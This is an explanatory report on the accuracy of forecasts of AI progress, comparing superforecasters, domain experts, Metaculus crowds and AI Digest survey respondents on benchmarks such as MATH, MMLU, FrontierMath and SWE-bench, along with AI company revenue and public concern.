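| MATH | 64.1% | 73% | 69.6% | 41st |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 82% | 86.4% | 66th |

Both results were well within Steinhardt's expectations, one slightly below the middle and one above it. The Hypermind group did better on MATH than the year before, and their narrow range included the result. On MMLU, GPT-4 scored far outside their range, and their median was off by more than in the first year. They had seen progress on both benchmarks exceed their forecasts, and their question stayed open until 14 August, four weeks after Steinhardt published his warning. So one year of feedback was followed by a large improvement on one benchmark and none on the other. The average may also have included old forecasts that nobody had updated.

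### Whether Steinhardt's reasons were right

Because Steinhardt had published his reasoning, he could check it as well as his numbers.

OpenAI researchers held the record on MATH in June 2023, after training GPT-4 further on mathematical text. Steinhardt put the gain over Minerva at about 18 points. He estimated that about 5 points came from a larger model, 4 from a better balance between model size and training data, 2 from more data overall, and 8 from an extra training step in which the model learned from its own correct step-by-step solutions. He subtracted 1 because OpenAI had used less specialized mathematical text than Google. Most of these factors had been on his list, with roughly the right sizes. But he had forgotten that bigger models usually train on more data, and had not considered that a new model might be worse than the old one in some respects. He had also expected most of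 the gains in step-by-step reasoning to come from how people used a model, but they seem to have come from how OpenAI trained it.

He had expected the largest gain to come from a better way than voting to choose among a model's solutions. OpenAI found one that added about 10 points, but the score didn't count because the researchers had trained on data that the contest rules excluded. Without that rule, the result would have been near 80% and at a much higher percentile of his forecast. On MMLU, he correctly expected most of the gain to come from general improvements to language models, though he underestimated the benefit of larger models.

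He rated his reasoning on MATH "good but not great". This self-assessment is weaker evidence of accuracy than the scores, because he was grading his own work and had to estimate the breakdown of the 18 points himself. OpenAI had published few details about GPT-4.

### Steinhardt's ranking of the forecasters

Steinhardt ranked five sources of forecasts from best to worst: the Metaculus crowd, himself (slightly behind), the AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the superforecasters in the same tournament, and the Hypermind group. Sarma and colleagues treat this as evidence about which types of forecaster are best calibrated on AI. They add that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters had not.

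The evidence for the ranking is limited. It comes from two benchmarks, and GPT-4 set or contributed to the record on both. Steinhardt had adjusted his MATH forecast toward the Metaculus median, so the top two were not independent. The institute's tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030 but not 2023, so he could not score its participants directly. Instead, he used the latest Metaculus forecast for 2024 as a stand-in for the truth and estimated the probability that the result would be above each group's 95th percentile. For the superforecasters, the probability was 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU, and for the AI experts it was 15% and 30%. For a good forecaster, it should be about 5%. The method was sensible in 2023, since Metaculus users had an extra year of information, but it assumes that Metaculus was right.

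The claim that researchers improved is also hard to test, though Planned Obsolescence too reported that they seemed to be getting better at anticipating scores on these benchmarks. The first-year evidence consisted of Steinhardt's expectations and remarks from colleagues, while the second-year evidence was his written forecasts and those of a small number of experts in a tournament. Steinhardt suspected that effort explained part of the difference. People who write down a distribution and stand to win something think harder than people making casual remarks, and those who volunteer may have been better forecasters to begin with.

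### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Participants mainly forecast whether AI, pandemics, nuclear war or other threats would kill a large part of humanity by 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had explained that ordinary tournaments suit such questions badly because feedback is slow and near-term events that can stand in for the long-term ones are hard to find. The XPT therefore combined long-run questions with others that would resolve within a few years, partly to see whether people who did well on the short-run questions held distinctive views about the long-run ones.

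The XPT had 169 participants. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts reverse the numbers. The experts specialized in different threats, so only some of them knew much about AI. Nine AI specialists gave a date for the arrival of advanced AI, compared with more than thirty superforecasters.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts, discussed the questions and revised their forecasts. Next, the organizers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the participants argued and revised again. They could win prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030 once those dates had passed, and for written arguments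 that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For the long-run questions, which nobody could score in time, the organizers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what another group of forecasters will say.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion did little to change either side's forecasts of the long-run threats. On MATH, however, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts substantially by the last stage. Their early forecasts, mostly from around July, gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would be above 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50.3%. Many of them may have missed the news or run out of time. The experts' early forecasts were much higher, perhaps because they knew about Minerva's score. One participant cited the Hypermind results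 as a warning against underestimating progress again, so feedback from the first tournament reached the second.

### How the XPT forecasts of AI progress turned out

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute published an analysis of them. A summary of the analysis, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress. For a benchmark, this is best read as the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one. QuALITY, the only new benchmark on the list, tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages of text.

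| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' errors on the three benchmarks were not very large. The MATH result, for instance, was at about their 79th percentile. The MATH and MMLU results were both above the superforecasters' 90th percentile. Both groups expected too little progress on all four measures, which suggests bias. The superforecasters underestimated progress more, even though they had revised their MATH forecasts upward.

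The Olympiad was the biggest surprise. Each year contestants try six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard, although none solved the sixth problem, usually the hardest. A year later several systems got a perfect 42 (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). The superforecasters had given gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance, for a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts had given it 8.6%, for a score of 0.84. Their log scores are further apart, at 3.8 and 2.5.

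After the result, some people argued that extending METR's trend in task time horizons would have predicted the gold medal. Others replied that a trend in software tasks cannot be applied directly to competition mathematics. XPT participants could not have used the trend, because METR published it in 2025. They did have the early MATH results, but a high score on ordinary competition problems with short answers was an uncertain guide to performance at the Olympiad, where contestants must write full proofs.

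How strongly the four results favor the experts over the superforecasters depends on how closely related the results are. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be the product of their probabilities, which is about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. The evidence would then favor the experts by about 65 to 1. If a single cause had produced all four results, the chance of all four would be the chance of the least likely one, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, a ratio of less than 4 to 1. The true ratio is between these two, probably nearer the lower one, because better language models drove all four results. The experts' figures may also depend on a small number of people.

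### Experts and superforecasters across all subjects

Across all resolved questions, experts answering in their own fields were about as accurate as the superforecasters. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about the 3rd percentile.

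The experts did better on AI but worse on climate technology, where forecasters made the opposite error:

| Result for 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The specialists were more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. One explanation is that people who work on a technology, or study it closely, tend to be optimistic about its progress. If so, the AI specialists may have done better partly because their field happened to speed up, and their advantage on AI scores is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it appears. Two fields are too few to establish this, but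 they do show that the superforecasters' caution helped them relative to the specialists when progress was slow.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk, including extinction, and found almost no relationship.

### Simple baselines and the median forecast

Individual participants, whether experts or superforecasters, failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extrapolated trends. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which asked about unlikely events that then did not occur, such as an attack with a biological weapon, or about quantities that changed slowly. On such questions, a prediction of no change is hard to beat, and a forecaster who gives some probability to dramatic change will usually score slightly worse.

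This result covers all 38 questions, and it doesn't show that a no-change rule is a good way to forecast AI. In July 2022 that rule would have put the best MATH score in 2024 at about 50%, and models passed that by almost 20 points within a year. In the first contest, predicting no change from August 2021 would have given 6.9% on MATH and about 49% on MMLU. The Hypermind forecasts were much too cautious, but they were closer to the June 2022 results on both benchmarks.

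Trend extrapolation is a stronger baseline, but its forecast depends on when the trend starts. Before Minerva, the record on MATH had been flat, so extending it would have predicted almost no progress. After Minerva, extending the average gain of 2.9 points a month would have predicted a score above 100% before the end of 2023. Steinhardt's group assumed that gains would slow to 60% of the old pace, which turned out to be almost exactly right, but they chose that number by judgment, informed by progress on other benchmarks. A fair comparison between people and trend extrapolation requires choosing the extrapolation method, including how it treats a ceiling, before the results are in.

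Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing the right kind of forecaster did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, an improvement more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. A median cancels errors that differ from person to person but cannot remove an error that most people share. The Hypermind figures, for example, combined forecasts from dozens of people and missed the MATH score by 38 points.

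### What the XPT forecasters predicted for 2030

The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is how much the most expensive single training run of an AI model will have cost by then. The median forecasts of both experts and superforecasters were between $100 million and $180 million. Planned Obsolescence called this a massive underestimate in 2023 and predicted that a single run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. According to a reader there who had read the tournament's report, the experts' early forecasts were much higher than the superforecasters' but fell during the discussions. If their early forecasts prove closer, the discussions will have made the experts less accurate on this question.

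Another question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of AI, would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, though Hadshar reports that only five of the experts answered it.

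## The record of crowd forecasts on Metaculus

Most forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores in 2021 and 2022 were too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says that nearly all AI forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026 were too low as well. Metaculus offers a broader test of whether forecasters generally underestimate AI, because its users have also forecast AI hardware, research output, company finances and laws. Four analyses of those questions, published between 2021 and 2023, found errors in both directions.

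### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus publishes a "Community Prediction", a median of its users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. In 2023 it also calculated a "Metaculus Prediction" by giving more weight to users with good records and then "extremizing" the result, or pushing it away from 50%, on the theory that combined forecasts tend to be too cautious. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 70% into 84%. Extremizing makes forecasts worse when the crowd is already too confident.

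Questions can stay open for years, so an analyst also has to decide which of the crowd's forecasts to score. The July 2021 analysis used the forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life. Metaculus staff averaged the score over the time a question was open, so a forecast that stood for two months counted twice as much as one that stood for a month. The tournament analysis used the last forecast before the question closed. Scores from these analyses are therefore not directly comparable.

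### The first 64 resolved questions

By July 2021, 64 AI questions had resolved: 41 yes-or-no questions, 16 about numbers and 7 about dates. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) describes the result as weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd expected too much progress.

That evidence came from the yes-or-no questions, which all had lead times under a year. The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17 of the 41 developments would happen, and 11 did. If the crowd were well calibrated and the questions were independent, 11 or fewer would happen only about 2.5% of the time, but one slow period in AI could have affected many of the questions at once. Some developments also failed to happen for reasons that had little to do with AI's abilities. In one case, researchers had met the technical target, but the question also required them to submit the work to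 a journal, and they had not.

On the numerical questions, eight results showed faster progress than the crowd expected and eight showed slower progress, so the crowd was not biased in either direction. But its ranges were much too narrow. Only two of the 16 results fell between the crowd's 25th and 75th percentiles, where about eight should have, and both were counts of research papers.

Seven of the 41 questions that asked for a date had resolved, and six of those seven events came earlier than the crowd's median. This is weak evidence of the opposite bias, because events that come early are the first to be counted. The crowd gave eleven of the 41 events at least a 25% chance of happening by the time of this count. Its probabilities implied that six or more of the eleven would have happened, but four had.

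The same problem affects any question, such as "Will AI do this by 2030?", that can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the deadline. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measured the effect on 2,018 Metaculus questions about all subjects. Only 35 had resolved before a deadline that was still in the future. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events relative to the forecasts by about 1.5 percentage points, which made the crowd look more cautious than it was. Todd's list has a similar weakness where it includes forecasts for the end of 2026 that AI had already beaten by October, because forecasts for that date that were too high could not yet count as misses.

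### Whether a Brier score of 0.207 is close to chance

In March 2023 another analyst pointed out that the community's average Brier score on a few dozen yes-or-no AI questions was 0.237, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Its average on all subjects was 0.126. The analyst also looked for features associated with poor scores, and found that scores were worse on questions where the crowd's forecast had moved too much by Augenblick and Rabin's test. But this was the only significant result among 17 correlations on 33 AI questions, and chance alone would produce about one. Questions with surprising outcomes also tend to have both large swings and poor scores, however well people update.

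Metaculus staff replied in May with an analysis of all 152 resolved AI questions on the site. They scored the numerical questions with the threshold-averaged version of the Brier score.

| Forecast | 64 yes-or-no questions | 88 numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No information (50%, or equal probability across the range) | 0.25 | 0.172 |

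The staff argued that a score of 0.207 is far from chance. Even a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right should expect a worse score on questions with a probability between about 30% and 70%. The staff also simulated the 64 questions assuming the crowd was perfectly calibrated, and the crowd scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

This shows that the crowd may have been well calibrated, but not that it knew much about which developments would happen. A forecaster who gives every question the same probability is also calibrated if that probability matches how often such questions resolve Yes. In the July 2021 set, 11 of the 41 developments happened, so always answering 27% would have earned a Brier score of 0.196. The crowd scored 0.203, which is slightly worse, though better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Nobody knew the 27% in advance, but a reasonable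 guess at it would have been enough to match the crowd, since any fixed answer from 19% to 34% would have scored at least as well.

The results on numerical questions are stronger. When the staff resampled the questions to test how much luck could matter, the crowd did as badly as the no-information forecast in less than one in a thousand resamples. But that forecast is easy to beat, because it gives an absurdly high benchmark score the same probability as a small improvement. None of the four analyses compared the crowd with a trend extrapolation, which would have been a harder test.

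Extremizing improved the yes-or-no forecasts but made the numerical ones slightly worse. A staff member explained that the crowd had already been overconfident on the numerical questions it forecast worst, which fits the narrow ranges in the 2021 analysis. The staff also cautioned that their AI questions covered export bans, company strategy and the popularity of research fields, so a good overall record doesn't guarantee a good forecast on any particular subject.

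### Bias by type of question

In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus, with cash prizes. The 111 questions had lead times from six months to more than six years, and 69 had clearly resolved by June 2023.

To test for bias, Prieto found the percentile of the crowd's forecast at which each result fell. He reversed the percentiles on questions where a lower number meant faster progress, such as those about perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. A high percentile therefore always meant more progress than expected. A good forecaster's results should be spread evenly across the percentiles. Prieto checked this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the actual spread and an even one. If 40% of results fell below the 25th percentile, for instance, the gap there would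 be 15 points. With 69 questions, a gap of about 16 points would be statistically significant, and Prieto found no significant gap.

The result changed when he separated the questions by type:

| Type of question | Example | Crowd's error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a test for AI models | Expected too little progress |
| Computing power | Total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers | Expected too much |
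| Publications | Number of new papers in a branch of machine learning | Expected too much |
| Economy | Market value of technology companies | Expected slightly too much, but not significantly |

The test on all the questions together did not detect these biases because they canceled out. The difference between benchmarks and the other types was statistically significant, though less clearly for the economic questions. But Prieto's tests treated every question as independent, so related errors make the evidence weaker than it looks. The benchmark result matches the tournament results on MATH and MMLU, but the same few years of progress in language models probably affected both.

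One interpretation is that AI improved surprisingly fast on well-defined tests, while its effects on the wider world lagged behind. Prieto doubted that the other questions could support this. Most machines on the list of the 500 fastest supercomputers run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest had no graphics processors, the chips normally used to train AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. A forecaster could therefore overestimate both quantities without expecting too much of AI itself.

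The crowd was also overconfident. More than half of the results below its median forecast also fell below its 10th percentile, compared with the fifth expected from a well-calibrated crowd. Prieto found no common cause for the biggest misses, and none of them came from a paper that, like Minerva's, was published just before the deadline. Questions with more forecasters did not get better forecasts, though nearly all had at least 25, which may already be enough.

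These results are consistent with the claim that forecasters underestimate progress on AI benchmarks, but they contradict the broader claim that forecasters always underestimate AI. Someone forecasting a benchmark score in 2023 had good reason to raise their estimate after seeing this record. Raising the crowd's forecasts of computing power and publications would have made them less accurate.

### Comparing log scores across tournaments

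Prieto used a version of the log score in which higher is better and zero is the score for spreading probability evenly over the question's range. The crowd's average score in the tournament was 0.701, and about 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. The average was 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus and 1.766 for an earlier series of AI questions, from late 2019 and early 2020. The crowd might therefore seem to have been unusually bad at forecasting AI and getting worse.

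One reason for doubt is that this score depends on the range the question writer chose. Suppose the crowd spreads its probability evenly between 60% and 70% on some benchmark, and the result is 66%. If the question allows answers from 0% to 100%, the crowd has put ten times as much probability near the result as an even spread would, and it scores ln 10, or about 2.3. If the question allows only 50% to 90%, the same forecast puts only four times as much probability there as an even spread would, and it scores about 1.4. Average scores on two sets of questions can therefore differ because the question writers chose different ranges.

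Lead time may also explain some of the gap between the AI questions and the rest of the site. Many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. Prieto found no strong evidence that tournament questions with lead times of about two years scored worse than those with lead times under a year. But that comparison cannot show how much better the crowd would have done if it could have updated its forecasts until shortly before the results came in.

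The earlier series' average of 1.766 comes from only 11 numerical questions. The forecasters were different too, a mix of top Metaculus users and specialists in AI safety. The lower score in the later tournament could reflect harder questions, narrower ranges, less skilled forecasters or bad luck, so it doesn't show that anyone's forecasting got worse.

Most of the tournament's results also date from before or very soon after the releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Nobody appears to have published a comparable analysis of AI questions that resolved from 2024 to 2026. The crowd's bias could have shrunk, grown or reversed since the tournament.

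### The long-running questions on general AI

Metaculus' best-known AI questions have not resolved. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when a single system would first be able to do a varied set of tasks. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* lists some of these tasks, including the mathematics section of a US college entrance test and exploring all 24 rooms of an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. A second question, on "general AI", also requires robotic skills and passing a two-hour test in which a person tries to expose the system as a machine.

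| When the crowd made the forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | | The Decoder |
| 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| Early 2026 | June 2028 | | Metaculus |
| After mid-May 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

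The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved about 26 years earlier in roughly a year, and was still close to that date at the start of 2025. According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), it then moved later during 2025, from July 2031 to November 2033. In 2026 it moved about three years earlier.

Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, attributes the pessimism of 2025 to two discoveries. Models trained to reason about mathematics and code had not become equally good at messier work, such as booking a flight. Much of their improvement also seemed to come from giving them more time to think, which was becoming expensive. Six months later, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), he largely withdrew the second argument because a new analysis had found that AI still completed tasks for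 about 3% of what a person would cost. Coding agents had also become useful about a year earlier than he might have guessed. Wiblin was explaining opinion among people who follow AI and did not survey Metaculus users, so they may have had other reasons.

In 2023, the crowd gave even odds that weakly general AI would arrive by January 2026, but the question was still open months after that date. One late event is little evidence about the crowd's calibration, and the delay may be partly due to the requirement that one system pass every test. The crowd has since become less uncertain about when general AI will arrive. In October 2025, the middle half of its forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045, and by the later forecast in 2026 it ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The late end moved almost nine years earlier and the early end about half a year, so the crowd narrowed its range mostly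 by giving less weight to late dates.

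## The one-year forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Prieto's analysis of Metaculus found that the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and perhaps slightly overestimated it in the economy. The AI Digest survey for 2025 asked the same people about both, with one deadline. Their median forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks, but they expected AI companies to earn only about half the revenue they did. Their forecast for how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem was about three times the actual number.

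### Who answered the 2025 survey

Two of the survey's three organizers belong to the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves rapidly. They chose questions that might show early whether events were following that scenario. Five were about benchmarks of skills useful in AI research, and the rest were about company revenue, public concern and OpenAI's ratings of its models' dangers.

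Most respondents were junior. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Nine in ten respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly, for example in human extinction.

A group with these views probably tends to expect fast progress. If its forecasts turn out about right, that tendency may be part of the reason, and a more typical group might have guessed too low. If even this group guesses too low, as it did on revenue, most other people would probably have been surprised too.

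### Forecasts and results on five benchmarks

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning tasks, such as making a program run faster | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
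| OSWorld | Simple computer jobs, such as adding page numbers to a document | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median respondent predicted 98% of the actual rise on FrontierMath, 94% on RE-Bench, 74% on OSWorld and 57% on Cybench, but overestimated the rise on SWE-bench Verified by about a quarter.

Some of the results, including the one for RE-Bench, are less reliable than they look. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 means no improvement on the code supplied, and 1 matches an expert's reference solution. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that human experts working for eight hours had a median score of 0.66 and a 90th percentile of 1.22, so the forecast of 1.1 meant that AI would overtake the typical expert and come close to the best. The result of 1.13 is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch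 AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better, but neither had a score.

The OSWorld result was 66.3% when Epoch AI published its review, and a later correction to 72.6% doubled the median forecaster's error. The corrected score is almost identical to the 72.4% that computer science students achieved. But the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web, so the scores at the start and end of the year are not strictly comparable.

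Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained the result, with a low of 70% for Cybench and a high of 87% for SWE-bench Verified. That suggests good calibration, but fewer than half of the people who answered each question gave a usable range, and they may have been the more careful ones. They also all forecast the same five numbers, so the hundreds of ranges provide at most five independent tests.

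### The announcement of o3

OpenAI announced o3 and its 24% score on FrontierMath about three weeks after the survey opened. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 people on the leaderboard who forecast before the announcement and 275 who forecast after it.

On FrontierMath, the median forecast was roughly 10% before the announcement, about 30 points below the eventual result, and roughly 50% afterwards, about 10 points above it. The overall median of 40% looks almost perfect only because it combines early forecasts that were much too low with a larger number of later ones that were somewhat too high. The organizers would have recorded a large underestimate if they had closed the survey in mid-December, or a moderate overestimate if they had opened it at the end of the month.

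The later forecasters were closer, so the news helped them, though their group also included different people. The researcher who reviewed the survey for Epoch AI thinks they overreacted slightly to the news and admits to the same mistake. In May 2025 this researcher expected the best score to finish clearly above 50% and thought even 75% was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that mastered both would score about 75%. But these levels did not predict well which problems models could solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without doing all the mathematics.

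Part of the overshoot may have come from a difference in measurement. The 24% was OpenAI's own figure, but Epoch AI's tests determined the answer to the forecasting question, and o3 scored at most about 18.7% on those. Someone who expected a gain of 26 points would have forecast 50% starting from 24%, but about 45% starting from 18.7%. The lower starting score would have halved the error.

### Why forecasters missed on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified

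A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts in writing. On Cybench, many argued that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, because a model that is good at hacking competitions might also be good at real attacks and would attract scrutiny. Others said that the tasks were hard, but didn't extrapolate from past scores or explain how they got from the difficulty to a number. The fastest professional team needed two minutes for the easiest task and about 25 hours for the hardest. Companies did publish their scores. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks Anthropic ran (82%).

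The survey also gave respondents an outdated starting point. It listed the best score as 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, which the organizers did not know at the time. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have produced a forecast of 72%, so the outdated figure could explain about half of the 20-point miss.

Respondents expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified because its coding tasks suited the new reasoning models, companies were working hard to raise their scores on it, and scores on other benchmarks had usually climbed quickly once they passed the middle of the range. Epoch AI's reviewer considers all three arguments sound and finds it slightly puzzling that the best score did not get closer to 90%. Mistakes in the benchmark probably affect only 5 to 10% of the problems, and between them, models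 have solved 87% of the problems. The reviewer suggests that chance may explain the gap and does not think forecasters as a group should change their views much because of it.

Here too, the starting figure may have contributed to the error. Some respondents started from o3's 72%, which did not count under the rules. The best score that counted in December was 62%. The median forecast of 88% was 16 points above o3's score, and adding 16 points to 62% gives 78%, which is much closer to the result. But other respondents started from 55%, so this cannot fully explain the error.

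### Revenue and public concern

Forecasters underestimated revenue the most. The organizers asked for the combined annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the 80% ranges contained the result, the lowest share for any numerical question.

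People disagree about how much of this error came from misjudging AI. Respondents may have misread the question as asking for total revenue during the year, which is lower than annualized revenue at the end of the year when revenue is growing. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, writes on Planned Obsolescence that she misread it this way. Her forecast of about $17 billion was very close to the companies' total revenue for 2025. But she got it by multiplying the survey's starting figure, which was already annualized, so the misreading didn't affect her forecast. Eli Lifland, one of the organizers, makes the same point about anyone who multiplied that figure. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two referred to the full year's revenue, and 22 were unclear.

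The starting figure is a more convincing explanation for the error. Its number for OpenAI dated from August 2024. By December the company was earning about $5.5 billion a year and Anthropic about $0.9 billion, for a total of $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow about 3.4 times, which from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion and removed about 40% of the error. The rest remains because revenue grew about 4.8 times, while many respondents wrote that they expected it to double or triple.

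Forecasters who could update their answers did better later on. On Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), the median of nine forecasters was $17.5 billion in March 2025, and the estimate from thirteen forecasters was $29.9 billion by August. The forecasters probably corrected most of their error using revenue reports that came out during the year, which respondents to a survey that closed in January did not have.

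The respondents made the opposite mistake on public concern, which they overestimated. Gallup, a polling company, asks Americans every month what they consider the country's most important problem. Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* matched the survey question and was resolved using the average share of Americans who named advances in computers or technology over the last four months of polls. That share had been about 0.4% in 2024. The median forecast was 2%, about the share who named crime or education in April 2025, and the result was 0.625%.

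A few respondents forecast more than 5%, expecting job losses and worries about safety to raise the figure. Epoch AI's reviewer suspects that others simply chose a small round number. Someone can be very concerned about AI and still name inflation as the biggest problem, so the result does not mean that few Americans worried about AI.

Revenue and public concern were both harder to extrapolate than benchmark scores because forecasters had less good data on them.

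### Forecasters with short and long timelines

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The organizers scored accuracy on a scale where higher is better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The early group averaged −0.014 and the later group 0.059. If the groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 39% of the time.

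The two groups may disagree more about what next year's scores mean than about what they will be. Lifland expected human-level AI around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued publicly that it is decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how much they trust benchmarks to measure progress toward human-level AI. A model could do very well on RE-Bench, for example, and still be unable to automate AI research. The benchmark's tasks give quick feedback and seldom involve several jobs at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

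The respondents were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for human-level AI was 2030. AI Futures Project suggests that a naive reading of this is that AI is on track for 2030. But respondents with later dates forecast the benchmarks at least as well, so the same reasoning supports their dates too, and one year of benchmark scores can't show which group is right about 2030.

### The 2026 survey so far

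The next survey closed on 25 January 2026, and its questions are due to resolve after 31 December. They cover benchmark scores, revenue, productivity gains from AI, and public opinion. Manifold has markets that match several of the questions.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI introduced in October 2025, combines each model's scores on at least four benchmarks, from a pool of more than three dozen, into a single number. The highest score at the start of 2026 was 154, and it had been rising by about 15.5 points a year, so extrapolating the trend gives about 170 for the end of 2026. Traders on Manifold expected somewhat faster progress. The odds on *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 172 in March and about 174 by April.

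Another question is how quickly METR's task time horizon is doubling. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* explains the calculation. The organizers take the models released over twelve months that set a record when they came out, plot the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date, and fit a straight line. The doubling time is the logarithm of 2 divided by the line's slope. Fitting a line to all the records makes the result less sensitive to one unusual measurement.

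In March, the implied median on this market was a doubling time of about 3.9 months. At that rate, the record would grow about eightfold in a year, from Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes to roughly 40 hours. One trader calculated a doubling time of 3.7 months from the records up to Claude Opus 4.6. By June, traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave a 96% chance that the record would exceed 20 hours during the year. METR's current tasks have a 16-hour limit, so the answer may depend on whether METR has harder ones ready. The rules allow a new set of tasks if it is clearly a successor and comparably difficult.

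Revenue has again grown quickly. The three companies' combined revenue was about $30 billion a year at the end of 2025. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was $110 billion, with a one in five chance of more than $300 billion. An estimate cited by Epoch AI put the whole generative AI industry's revenue at about $175 billion a year in June 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to account for most of the market for leading models. If those two earned only half of the industry's revenue, their total was about $88 billion, nearly three times what all three companies were earning in December.

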